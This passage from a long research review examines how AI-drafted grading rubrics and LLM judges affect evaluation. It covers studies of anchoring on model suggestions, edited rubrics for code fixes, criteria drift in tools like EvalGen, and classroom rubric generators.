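| Making the rubrics uniform | 5 | Using the same term throughout |

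Reviewers missed some mistakes. In a later run, the judge rejected five fixes for supposedly not compiling, though all five had passed the original failing test. Shi and colleagues traced this to a rubric that required programmers to update a file and add its dependencies, even if their fix didn't use that file.

### How much a small edit can change

Edit distance counts changed characters, and changing a few characters can completely change a standard. Replacing "must" with "may" has an edit distance of 3, or about 0.15% of a typical draft, but it turns a requirement into an option. In Shi and colleagues' sample rubric, the requirement to give the variable its value where it is defined is about 100 characters long. Deleting it would change a typical draft by only 5%, but a programmer who set the value in a constructor could then pass.

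To test the effect on real verdicts, Shi and colleagues had Gemini judge 115 fixes for 48 of the bugs. Three raters had already labelled each fix and discussed their disagreements until they agreed, finding 44 fixes valid and 71 invalid. In the table, recall is the share of valid fixes that the judge accepted, and precision is the share of accepted fixes that were valid.

| What the judge worked from | Recall | Precision | Kappa with the human labels |
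|---|---|---|---|
| Edited rubric | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Unedited draft | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Unedited draft written without the template | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| The known fix, with no rubric | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

An unedited draft helped the judge no more than the known fix it came from. Editing provided nearly all of the benefit of a rubric. The template, also human work, accounts for the difference between 0.29 and 0.38.

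The rates imply that the judge accepted 29 of the 44 valid fixes with the draft rubrics and 41 with the edited ones. Shi and colleagues write that the edits also removed errors that had led the judge to accept invalid fixes, but the number of invalid fixes it accepted rose slightly, from 19 to 22. Precision went up only because the number of valid fixes accepted rose faster. The editing mainly made the standard more lenient, as one would expect from editors who spent most of their time deleting requirements.

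In total, the judge accepted 48 fixes with the drafts and 63 with the edited rubrics, so at least 15 of the 115 verdicts changed. Noise in the judge could explain some of those changes, but probably not most of a shift this large and one-sided. Changing 14% of a rubric's text can evidently have a large effect on which work passes.

The second row of the table also suggests that if a reviewer could only approve or reject drafts, not edit them, accepting every draft would have left the judge rejecting a third of the valid fixes. If the reviewer had instead rejected every draft that needed a change, six of the 50 would have been kept.

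The improvement in kappa is less certain than the change in verdicts, because the raters used the edited rubrics when they labelled the fixes. If an editor deleted a draft's requirement for a new test, raters using the edited version would accept a fix without one. A judge using the draft would reject that fix, and the study would count the rejection as the judge's error. If the raters had used the drafts instead, the drafts would probably have scored better. This is a serious concern because the researchers' preliminary study found that people's verdicts change with the rubric they use.

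There is still a good argument that the edited rubrics were better. The written reasons show that developers were removing requirements that would reject a correct fix because it differed from the known one, which is a mistake under almost any view of programming. The gain of 0.19 in kappa probably reflects both a real improvement and the advantage developers had because they also supplied the labels.

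### Why there were so few additions

Only three of the 50 drafts gained any new content. Shi and colleagues infer that the model tends to write too much and rarely leaves out anything important. That is plausible for these bugs, because the model had the known fix, a template listing what to cover, and a narrow task in which the main requirement is that a particular error stops occurring.

However, editors who missed the omissions would have left the same record. In *RubricBench*, models wrote drafts without a known answer and missed about half or more of what human annotators had asked for, so omissions are common in at least some kinds of drafting.

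The accuracy figures can't show which explanation is right. If a draft lacked a requirement and no editor added it, the raters labelled the fixes without it, and the judge applied the same incomplete rubric. The raters and the judge would agree that a fix was valid, and the missing requirement would never be counted as an error.

The editors helped create one gap when they deleted the constraint that "changes must be minimal" from the drafts as needless. When the raters later labelled the fixes, they disagreed about 34 of them, and 9 of those disagreements were over whether to accept changes that went beyond the bug. Unnecessary changes also accounted for 9 of the 25 cases in which the judge's verdict differed from the raters' final answer. The constraint's value became clear only when people had to grade fixes that broke it, and Shi and colleagues now propose a similar general rule that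 a fix with unnecessary changes is invalid.

They also suggest letting reviewers test a rubric on a varied set of fixes before they confirm it. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that operate PowerPoint, already has a similar step. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 drafted its rubrics, including the scoring code. Six experts then revised them, exchanged them for a second review, and simulated different degrees of completion to check whether the scores were correct. If an editor builds a half-finished slide and it gets full marks, they have found an omission in the rubric that they might not have noticed by rereading it.

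### The pull of a suggestion

If editors do overlook omissions, anchoring may be part of the reason. Anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgment. Someone who starts with a blank page has to ask what good work requires, but an editor with a draft can more easily ask whether each line is acceptable, and will usually accept a plausible one.

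The most detailed measurements of this effect with language models come from a different task, labelling passages of text by theme. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 paid online workers, who produced over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 labels for the quotes, such as "employers" or "getting back to normal". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

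One group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels in the unaided group and 81% to 87% in the groups that saw them. With highlighting, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38%.

Schroeder and colleagues then calculated F1 scores for GPT-4 as if the human labels were the correct answers.

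| Label | F1 against unaided people | F1 against people who saw GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Mistrust or scepticism | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but people's labels had moved closer to them. The score for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people saw its suggestions instead. The effect was largest where GPT-4 and the unaided group had used a label differently, and absent for the label they already agreed on. It could also change a study's conclusions. Unaided people found four quotes in which someone based a health decision on data, while people given text suggestions found 19.

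The workers did not notice any loss. In the New York experiments, those who saw GPT-4's suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. Schroeder and colleagues describe these effects as small to medium. Workers with suggestions failed simple comprehension checks no more often than unaided workers. They also took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 for unaided workers, although part of the difference may come from an extra question asking them to rate the suggestions.

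The suggestions may have improved some of the labels. With 20 to choose from, a tired worker could easily forget one, and a suggestion would remind them of it. People also often disagreed on this material without any help, so the model had no clearly correct answer to lead them away from. But the experiment shows that labels people have reviewed in this way are poor evidence of how well the model agrees with people. The same concern applies to the Google study, in which Gemini drafted the rubrics, people labelled fixes with the edited versions, and Gemini was then scored against those labels.

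Nobody in this experiment edited a rubric, so applying its results to rubrics is an inference. An editor may take more care with a criterion than with a label, because a criterion affects every piece of work the rubric grades and a label affects only one quote. The Google developers changed 88% of the drafts, so they did not accept whatever they saw. They were also experienced engineers who had to justify their edits to a colleague. Schroeder and colleagues themselves say that paid online workers may be especially easy to influence.

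AI recommendations still influence experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, both on their own and with an AI recommendation. In their final estimates, the recommendation had a weight of about 0.5, only slightly less than their own independent assessment. An expert who thought 40% and saw a recommendation of 60% would end up at roughly 50%. Experts moved toward the recommendation whether it would make their estimate better or worse, and they moved further under time pressure.

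These experts had independent estimates to compare with the AI's. An editor who has seen only the draft has no such estimate, so the draft could influence them more strongly. But requirements can't be averaged the way numbers can, so the figure of 0.5 can't be applied to rubrics. Expert editors probably anchor on the draft to some extent, especially in what they fail to add, but nobody has measured how much.

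### Changing who goes first

One way to limit anchoring is to have people commit to something before they see a draft. *Xpertbench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and medicine, partly does this. Practitioners with at least three years' experience write each task and a reference answer before Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric from both. The practitioner who wrote the task, or another expert, then turns the draft into a list of usually 15 to 40 yes-or-no checkpoints.

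The experts also weight each checkpoint by labeling it Essential, Important or Optional and giving it a number from 1 to 10, with no rule about how many may be Essential. A second expert in the same field checks every criterion and its weight, and returns the rubric for revision until no problems remain. Senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks.

People contribute much more of the standard this way than they did in Gunjal and colleagues' training data, where nobody edited the drafts. The reference answer also records what an expert thought good work looked like before any model had suggested criteria. But a single good answer doesn't show which of its parts are essential or what other answers would be equally good, so the draft is still the first attempt at those questions. ByteDance's description of the procedure doesn't include a count of edits, as Google's does, so it is unclear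 whether the experts rebuilt the drafts or mostly approved them.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark*, by Shaik, Gomes and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), had experts, rather than a model, write the first draft of each rubric. The experts wrote an average of 45 criteria for each of 120 difficult questions about business documents. A language model then flagged faults in the wording, such as a criterion that combined two claims or repeated another one. An expert could keep, reword, split, merge or delete each flagged criterion. Another reviewer then ran the model again on the revised rubric and dealt with any remaining flags. A rubric usually needed two or three rounds.

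They were also concerned that one person's work could anchor another's, so for some questions, experts from a different organisation than the question and answer writers wrote the rubrics. The aim was to record what an independent expert would require, with less influence from the question writer's framing of the problem.

The experts' first drafts had many of the same faults as a model's. One criterion required an answer to propose raising the share of participants who achieve self-sufficiency from 18% to 35% over five years. That was only one example of a suitable measurable goal, and the revised criterion accepts any concrete, measurable goal. Google's developers had fixed the same fault in Gemini's drafts by loosening requirements that copied the known fix. Other criteria, such as "Defines attack surface properly", were too vague to apply. Shaik and colleagues conclude that experts reliably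 produce correct answers but need several attempts to turn them into separate, unambiguous criteria.

A model that only flags faults has less influence than one that writes the draft. It also seems safer than letting a model rewrite the experts' wording, which lowered the judge's agreement with people in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. But even tidying the criteria can change the standard, because each criterion counts equally in the benchmark's main score, which is the share of criteria an answer meets. One original criterion gave two reasons why injecting carbon dioxide into oil fields is less associated with carbon removal, and the experts split it in two. After the split, an answer with only one of the reasons would score 1 out of 2 instead of 0 out of 1, and an answer with both would earn two points instead of one. Merging criteria has the opposite effect. An expert who accepts a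 flag about wording may therefore unintentionally change how much a reason counts toward the score.

Splitting, merging and deleting criteria don't fix omissions. The experts' options did not include adding a criterion, so a missing requirement would have to come from one of the people who wrote or reviewed the rubric, who at least started without a model's list.

In a third arrangement, a person writes the rubric and a model comments on it. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, asked 36 people, nearly all of them students, to create rubrics for social media advertisements and public speaking. GPT-4.1 gave them feedback in one of three forms, with 12 people in each group. The first was an overall score with a general comment. The second gave separate scores for whether the rubric's criteria suited the task, whether its levels were distinct, and whether its language was descriptive.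 The third, the full iRULER system, also explained each score and could show what a better rubric would look like.

People who used the full iRULER system produced rubrics that scored 86.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 79.7 and 78.4 for the other two groups. A language model scored the rubrics on the same three qualities that iRULER had coached people on, so the system had an obvious advantage. Bai and colleagues checked their automatic scoring against human experts for essays, but not for rubrics.

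The iRULER experiment found no significant difference between groups in people's sense of control or in the time they took, although the paper's introduction describes iRULER as more controllable than the alternatives. With 12 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether AI feedback makes people feel more or less in control than writing alone.

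How much of a rubric a person has written in such a system is also debatable. iRULER can recommend criteria, write the descriptions of every level, and generate a complete replacement rubric that the user adopts with one click. Someone who begins with a blank table and clicks that button is then editing a model's draft. One participant complained that the AI's revisions were longer, so they had to reread and then shorten the text. The Google developers did something similar with most of their drafts.

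### Time savings and a missing experiment

People usually start with a draft to save time. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for generating and refining rubrics automatically, recommends that human experts always review the results and claims that this is still enormously faster than writing rubrics by hand. *PPT-Eval* also reports that drafts greatly sped up the work, though the rubrics still took about 150 hours of human effort. They may be right, but neither team timed people doing the same work without a draft. Shi and colleagues plan to compare how long an expert takes to refine a rubric with how long it takes to grade a large set of fixes by hand.

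Researchers who timed related tasks have found little evidence that AI help saves time. Workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study were no faster with suggestions. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course, teaching assistants who had AI help with their feedback spent about as long on grading as those who did not, though an automatic scorer rated their students' final drafts about five percentage points higher. Reviewing a suggestion takes time too, and people may use any time they save to do the job more thoroughly. Drafts could well save more time on rubrics, because writing a 40-item rubric from scratch takes longer than picking a label.

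*RubricBench* compared rubrics that people wrote from scratch with unedited drafts, and Shi and colleagues compared unedited drafts with edited ones. To find out how anchoring affects a rubric, researchers would need to randomly assign similar experts either to edit a draft or to write a rubric from scratch. A separate group could then list the requirements that each rubric lacks, and graders could apply both rubrics to the same work. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind, and *Rubricon* lists the best way for people and AI to collaborate on such evaluations as a question for future research.

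The evidence shows only that careful editors find and remove bad requirements in a draft, and that doing so changes the verdicts. It is unknown whether they also notice what is missing as often as they would if they had written the rubric from scratch.

### Drafted criteria in peer review, grants and hiring

Developers of AI tools for professional decisions have begun to automate the choice of criteria as well, and some designs give people little chance to edit them. In *RubricReviewer*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a peer-review system that writes a separate rubric for each paper, then uses it to produce both the review and the final assessment. They object that earlier AI reviewers left their criteria implicit. An explicit rubric is better in that respect because a journal editor could read it and disagree, but in the process they describe, the rubric feeds directly into the review.

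*ReviewGrounder* (2026) keeps people more involved, though its rubrics grade reviews rather than papers. Its researchers started from the reviewer guidelines of three major machine-learning conferences and refined eight general criteria with feedback from human experts. These include whether a review describes the paper's main contribution accurately and supports its criticism with evidence. The system then adapts the criteria to each paper using a reference review, so people can examine all eight closely without having a say in the specific demands made for a particular paper.

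*APRES* (2026) uses a language model to search for criteria that predict a paper's future impact, then uses those criteria to evaluate and revise papers. The people who built it chose impact as the target, but the standard comes from whatever predicts impact. If clear writing or a fashionable topic predicts impact better than careful method does, the search will favour it, even if no scientist would have put it first.

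*SAGE* (2026) breaks a grant funder's own rubric down into 8 criteria, 37 subcriteria and 228 specific aspects. A model judges an application on each aspect and assembles the results into a preliminary review, which a human expert can inspect and edit. The funder sets the broad standard, but a criterion such as feasibility could be broken down into many different sets of aspects, each favouring slightly different applications. An expert who spent one minute on each aspect would need nearly four hours per application, so in practice a reviewer would probably check a selection and trust the rest.

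The hiring platform in *Better Together* (2025) requires even less input from the employers whose standard it applies. An employer supplies a job description, and the platform generates a list of relevant skills and an interview plan. An AI interviewer then questions each candidate for 30 to 40 minutes, and a language model rates every skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". The employer also gets a combined score from 0 to 100 and a link to the recording and transcript, which recruiters usually don't open. A recruiter who looks only at the score couldn't tell if the list left out a skill the job depends on.

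## How people discover their criteria while grading

A recruiter who did read the platform's list of skills might still miss a gap in it, because some requirements come to mind only when two candidates differ on them. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same is true of rubrics, so nobody can fully check one just by reading it. The paper defines a rubric's faults by how it treats actual work, which someone reading only the rubric has to imagine. A criterion is unfair if it fails work that does what the task intended, and a rubric is incomplete if no criterion covers a difference that matters between two pieces of work.

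### A criterion that two answers bring to light

In an invented example from Hasanbeig and colleagues, a user with a small sales workbook asks for a Total column on the third-quarter sheet, with no changes to the other sheets. The rubric looks complete, with three criteria: the sheet gains a column labelled Total, each total equals the sum of its row, and no other sheet changes.

Suppose one row holds monthly sales of 100, 120 and 130. The first attempt puts a formula in the Total cell, and the second pastes in the number 350. Both cells show 350, and both attempts meet all three criteria. If the user later corrects the 120 to 150, the first total changes to 380, but the second stays at 350. Most users would want the first version, but a grader may not think of this until they have seen both. They can then add a fourth criterion, that the totals must update when the monthly figures change.

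A third attempt uses formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet. The grader has to decide whether the ban on changes covers appearance. Whoever wrote the rubric may never have considered that question.

Comparison can also change how much a familiar quality counts. In a 1998 study by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, people who saw only a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces judged it more favourably than other people judged a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. A teacher who reads essays one at a time might similarly mark down an essay for a few visible slips and overlook how much more it contains than the others.

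But comparing attempts only helps where they differ. If both attempts had contained pasted-in numbers, nothing would have prompted the fourth criterion. Hasanbeig and colleagues had a system revise rubrics automatically by comparing attempts from three models. Some revisions made the rubric worse, for example by accepting a mistake all three models had made.

### EvalGen and criteria drift

In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues introduced the term "criteria drift" for the way people's criteria change as they grade. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) had already described "concept evolution", in which a person's idea of a category such as spam can change while they label examples of it. Shankar and colleagues observed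 something similar among developers who had a language model to suggest criteria.

EvalGen is a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, which may be short programs or prompts that ask a language model to judge the output. While EvalGen runs these checks, the developer gives individual outputs a thumbs up or down. For each criterion, EvalGen picks the check that agrees best with those grades, and the developer can start another round.

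Shankar and colleagues score a set of checks by its "alignment" with a person's grades:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2\,C\,(1-F)}{C + (1-F)}$$

Here $C$ is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, and $F$ is the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail. The score is high only if the checks catch most bad outputs and pass most good ones.

The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses criteria without human help. They used 100 product descriptions, 49 of which they had graded as bad. Both systems wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. SPADE's nine checks caught 49% of the bad ones, while EvalGen's four checks, for criteria the researchers had chosen, caught 73%. SPADE's alignment score was 0.54 and EvalGen's was 0.66. On a second task, using transcripts of doctor-patient calls, EvalGen caught no more bad outputs than SPADE but used three checks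 instead of five.

Letting people choose the criteria therefore helped, at least on one task. But the formula counts a person's grades as correct, and the user study gave reasons to doubt that those grades are stable.

Nine practitioners who had built software with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. In their starting task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags. Six participants immediately asked for suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded some outputs first. All but one were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. They typically removed a few and added one or two of their own.

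Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They wanted new criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had started by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require this only of most entities.

The criterion about hashtags caused a different problem, because two participants disagreed about what it meant. One thought the model should not extract Nike at all from a tweet containing #Nike, while the other accepted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same check, a program that looked for the # character. It matched the second participant's grades but not those of the first, who had worked out what they meant by the criterion only after grading several outputs.

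Another participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. One who did not start by grading said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. When asked whether the final checks aligned with their grades, the nine participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

Adding a criterion for a newly discovered fault is easy to defend, but the change from "all" to "most" is harder to interpret. The two developers may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5-Turbo could manage. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria may never settle, because the criteria depend on the outputs and a new model will produce different ones. That is plausible, but a study of nine people with 40 minutes each can't show what would happen over months of grading.

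### Later evidence from practitioners

*Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) reports similar difficulties among eight practitioners who set up a judge to choose the best model for writing news headlines. Participants expected to need several rounds to get their criteria right, and one struggled because the tool asked for criteria before showing any outputs. They also tended to think about accuracy first and style later. Someone who approves a rubric early in a project may therefore not notice that it barely covers style.

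In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners discover criteria gradually as they read a model's scores. They then built Attune, a scoring system that tries to find the criteria in advance. Attune has a language model compare records in pairs, such as two essays or two patients, and derives criteria from the reasons the model gives.

Eight experts used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. Some found gaps in the derived criteria. An emergency surgeon added age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children, and a teaching assistant added opening hooks and grammatical errors to the criteria for essays. But the experts generally trusted the criteria quickly and rarely went back to change them after inspecting them once.

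Perhaps criteria drawn from the actual work leave less to discover. The experts may also have stopped looking too soon. Some added a criterion of their own, saw that no record met it, and felt reassured that Attune's list was complete. That is weak evidence, because a failed guess rules out only one missing criterion. Chopra and colleagues did not measure whether people relied on the system too much, and they warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its judgments.

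### What experts, lay users and models ask for

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of people's criteria before and after they see outputs. The participants were ten experts (five dietitians and five maths teachers) and ten lay users who had previously had help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person worked on three tasks in one field, such as advising someone with Crohn's disease or giving a hint to a student stuck on an equation. They spent about 10 minutes per task writing criteria from the prompt alone. They then read three answers, from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and spent about 15 minutes adding or revising criteria. Five language models went through the same two steps.

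| Task | An expert's criterion | A lay user's criterion | A model's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereal | Recommend cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugars and at least 10% for fibre and protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the added sugars in detail, with their potential impact |
| Crohn's disease | Set a fluid goal in ounces equal to half the person's weight in pounds | Define the disease and its impact | Give clear, actionable advice tailored to a 25-year-old woman with the disease |
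| Algebra hint | Offer another approach, such as using the order of operations | Walk the student through from the beginning and show where they are | Guide the student without solving the entire problem |

The experts drew on their training, the lay users asked for what they would need to understand an answer, and the models mostly restated the task. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each about asking the user follow-up questions, while the models wrote none before or after seeing answers. This resembles a finding in *RubricBench*, where drafted rubrics took impossible or incomplete requests as given. The researchers used minimal prompts and models from 2024, so newer models with better instructions might do considerably better.

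After reading the answers, the experts paid more attention to presentation. Dietitians went from no criteria about making the answer understandable to an average of 4.2. Teachers went from none to 1.8 on visual formatting, which lay users had asked for from the start. New or revised criteria on follow-up questions fell to 0.6 per dietitian, but the dietitians may still have been relying on the ones they wrote earlier.

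Some added criteria addressed faults in the answers. After one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, the dietitian added a ban on the paleo diet and carb cycling. Other additions copied features of an answer. After one answer opened by telling the user that the cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian required a verdict "right away". Models also added criteria this way. One model's criteria did not include identifying the cereal's high sugar content until the model was given an answer that did so, although a dietitian had required this from the beginning.

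Szymanski and colleagues call the growing similarity between the three groups convergence, but it was far from complete. One model's criteria called for an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but GPT-4o's criteria included the next steps as well.

### Learning, or copying what was on the page

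The researchers ask whether such changes are real drift or closer to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples and does badly on new ones. Their design answers this only in part. The ban on the two diets cannot have been copied from the answer, which had recommended them. People did not copy the models' criteria either, since they wrote their own independently. In EvalGen and Attune, by contrast, people saw a model's criteria as well as the work, so anchoring on those criteria could also have influenced them.

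For the criteria that resembled an answer, both explanations remain possible. A dietitian who had never thought about the order of the advice could see an answer that led with the verdict and rightly recognise it as better. The same dietitian might have demanded a gradual explanation if all three answers had used one. Everyone in a field read the same answers, so the researchers couldn't check which explanation was right. They also had no group that spent the extra 15 minutes without seeing answers, so some new criteria may have come from more time to think.

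A better test would randomly assign different sets of answers to similar experts. If the experts were learning what good advice requires, their lists of criteria should become more alike as they read more. If they were mainly reacting to the particular answers they read, each list should continue to reflect those answers. Other experts could then apply the lists to new answers and see which lists missed important faults.

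In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers grew more familiar with their criteria over the first two rounds, but not necessarily more accurate. They tended to find answers with more references more credible, whether or not the references were authentic or relevant.

A grader's standard can also shift when the mix of work changes. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted coloured dots. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. Graders might likewise start to count smaller faults as failures once a better model makes serious ones rare.

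Regrading some old work can reveal such a shift. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), participants rated the same control ideas in two waves. If someone's rating of a control idea rose from 4 to 5, the researchers subtracted one point from that person's later ratings of AI-generated ideas. A team could do the same by mixing a few old answers into each new batch. It would learn how far its standard had moved, but would still have to decide whether the new standard was better.

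### Grading first, writing first and grading again

An editor who grades some work before opening a drafted rubric makes those judgments without the draft's influence. Both EvalGen participants who graded first found doing so very useful, and one discovered rules that were not in the prompt. The best evidence on whether it matters if people judge before or after seeing AI advice comes from a different setting. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain judge the guilt of three fictional defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI system also assessed each case, and its third assessment was always wrong. One group recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other saw the assessment first.

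| Share of people who were correct | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| AI wrong, when confirming or changing its assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| AI right, own judgment in both cases | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Judging first helped a great deal when the AI was wrong, but most of the advantage disappeared once people saw its assessment, and the remaining gap was too small to be statistically reliable. An editor's first grades are therefore most useful if they stay on record and the drafted rubric has to account for them. The last row shows that people did better with the AI's help when it was right, which favours showing drafts early.

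Szymanski and colleagues recommend instead that experts write criteria from the task alone and review outputs later. Experts can then record requirements such as follow-up questions before any answer narrows their attention. But they would probably still miss the spreadsheet formula, and practitioners in the other studies found it hard to write criteria without examples. To combine the two procedures, an expert could write a short list, grade a few varied answers, revise the list, and only then look at what a model's draft adds. Nobody seems to have tested this sequence, and Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether their own approach makes scores more reliable.

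Revising a criterion leaves earlier grades out of date. In the spreadsheet example, the attempt with the pasted total would keep full marks unless someone graded it again under the fourth criterion. Grading the same work again also means that any change in the automatic score comes from the rubric, apart from some noise in the judge. But regrading 20 answers after each of three revisions means 60 more gradings. Attune's users kept this manageable by grading three to eight records each and using them to check later changes. With so few, they could easily fit the rubric to those particular records, so they would need fresh ones from time to time.

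### The objection that unaided graders are inconsistent

Dietz, in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, accepts that grading first removes anchoring but objects that it leaves people without support. Graders must reduce a long answer and a complex rubric to one number, and they interpret the rubric differently or overlook relevant information. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz et al., 2025) calls the result "black-box labelling", because nobody can easily tell why an answer got its label. A team that adjusts its judge to match those labels builds the graders' inconsistencies into the judge.

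This is a serious objection to treating first grades as the truth, because Google's raters agreed poorly when each used their own rubric. The objection is weaker if the first round is meant to find criteria, because disagreement can then be useful. The two EvalGen users who disagreed about #Nike found an ambiguity that neither would have noticed by approving the words "no hashtags".

Tools can also support people's judgment without showing them a model's verdict. Kulesza and colleagues found that tools for structured labelling made people more consistent even as their concepts changed. *FARPLS* (2024) reports that a system for comparing robot movements raised people's average consistency score from 0.79 to 0.89, though they took significantly longer. Neither result concerns rubrics for written work, and consistent graders can still be wrong, as when they all accept the same faulty draft.

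The evidence for the opposite danger, that people blindly agree with the system when they see its assessment first, is also weaker than Dietz suggests. Dietz cites the Spanish experiments to say this usually happens, but in the first one, only 15 of the 76 people who saw the wrong assessment first agreed with it. Another 35 chose "medium", the middle of the three ratings, so the bad advice seems to have left more people undecided than convinced.

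As a remedy, Dietz proposes that people decide which pieces of information each answer needs, while a language model searches the answers for them. People then write their criteria before grading, and they don't have to give a single overall score. Dietz also wants to help people add to the list while they read answers, which allows for criteria drift. This approach suits questions where a good answer mostly needs to include the right facts. It would help less with the spreadsheets, since both contain the correct total of 350.

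## Teachers who start from a generated rubric

A teacher with thirty essays to return is unlikely to write criteria, grade a sample and revise the criteria before looking at a model's draft rubric. Classroom rubric generators are quicker.

### From a description to a filled grid

In Microsoft Teams, a teacher enters the assignment's title, description and grade level, and can also select official learning standards. The example in Microsoft's *Getting started creating rubrics with AI* is an eighth-grade rubric on literary devices that uses two reading standards from the Common Core, which many US states have adopted. The teacher then picks a scale, such as Excellent to Poor or Yes and No. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, suggests criteria, and the teacher can add others. The software then writes the description of every level.

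By this point the teacher has chosen the assignment's topic, the number of levels and, at least by accepting suggestions, the criteria. They have not written the descriptions that separate Good from Fair, which will decide many grades. They may not have set any weights, because points are off by default. A teacher who turns points on can spread the percentages evenly with one click. In a five-row rubric for a persuasive essay, that would give the spelling row the same 20% weight as the argument row.

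Microsoft's *Rubric Generation*, a guide to responsible use, says the teacher must review and approve the content before students see it. Microsoft warns that the feature "can't understand meaning or evaluate accuracy", so the teacher has to do both. The teacher has the final decision on every cell, but approves the rubric by saving it and attaching it to the assignment, and those steps are the same whether the teacher spent ten minutes editing or none. A school that wanted a second teacher to check each rubric, as Google's developers did with theirs, would presumably have to arrange that itself.

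Microsoft tested the feature by having teachers assess how relevant and useful the rubrics were. That is a sensible first test, but it doesn't show whether those teachers would give the same grades with the rubrics as without them.

### A workshop with 25 teachers

*AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (Riahi, Patukale and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of teachers using such a tool. In summer 2025, the researchers held workshops for 19 middle-school and 6 high-school teachers. The teachers first wrote a rubric by hand for a task in which students build a program from ready-made blocks. They then wrote a prompt using North Carolina's computer science standards and had MagicSchool, an AI platform for schools, generate a rubric for comparison. Finally, they assessed a sample program with the generated rubric, once on their own and once with the platform's chatbot.

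Afterwards, they rated their agreement with 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement about the generated rubric | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The differences between levels were clear | 4.13 |
| It fitted the goals of the assignment | 4.00 |
| The criteria were clearly written | 3.94 |
| It had the focus areas the teacher wanted to grade | 3.81 |
| The language suited the students' grade | 3.50 |
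| It was easy to modify for the classroom | 3.50 |
| It would be fair to students with different learning needs | 3.13 |
| Adding, removing or revising criteria was easy | 2.75 |

The unrounded averages, such as 3.9375, are multiples of one sixteenth, so probably only 16 of the 25 teachers answered this survey.

In discussion, the teachers described the drafts as strong starting points that they still needed to revise. Several groups had found it hard to say what separates a 2 from a 3 or a 3 from a 4, and the tool gave them wording for every level. They also complained that the wording was often generic or wrong for the grade, and that some drafts missed or misjudged what they wanted to assess. In one case an optional feature of the program became a main scoring criterion. Some teachers wanted to adjust the points without regenerating the rubric, because regenerating it could also change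 wording they liked.

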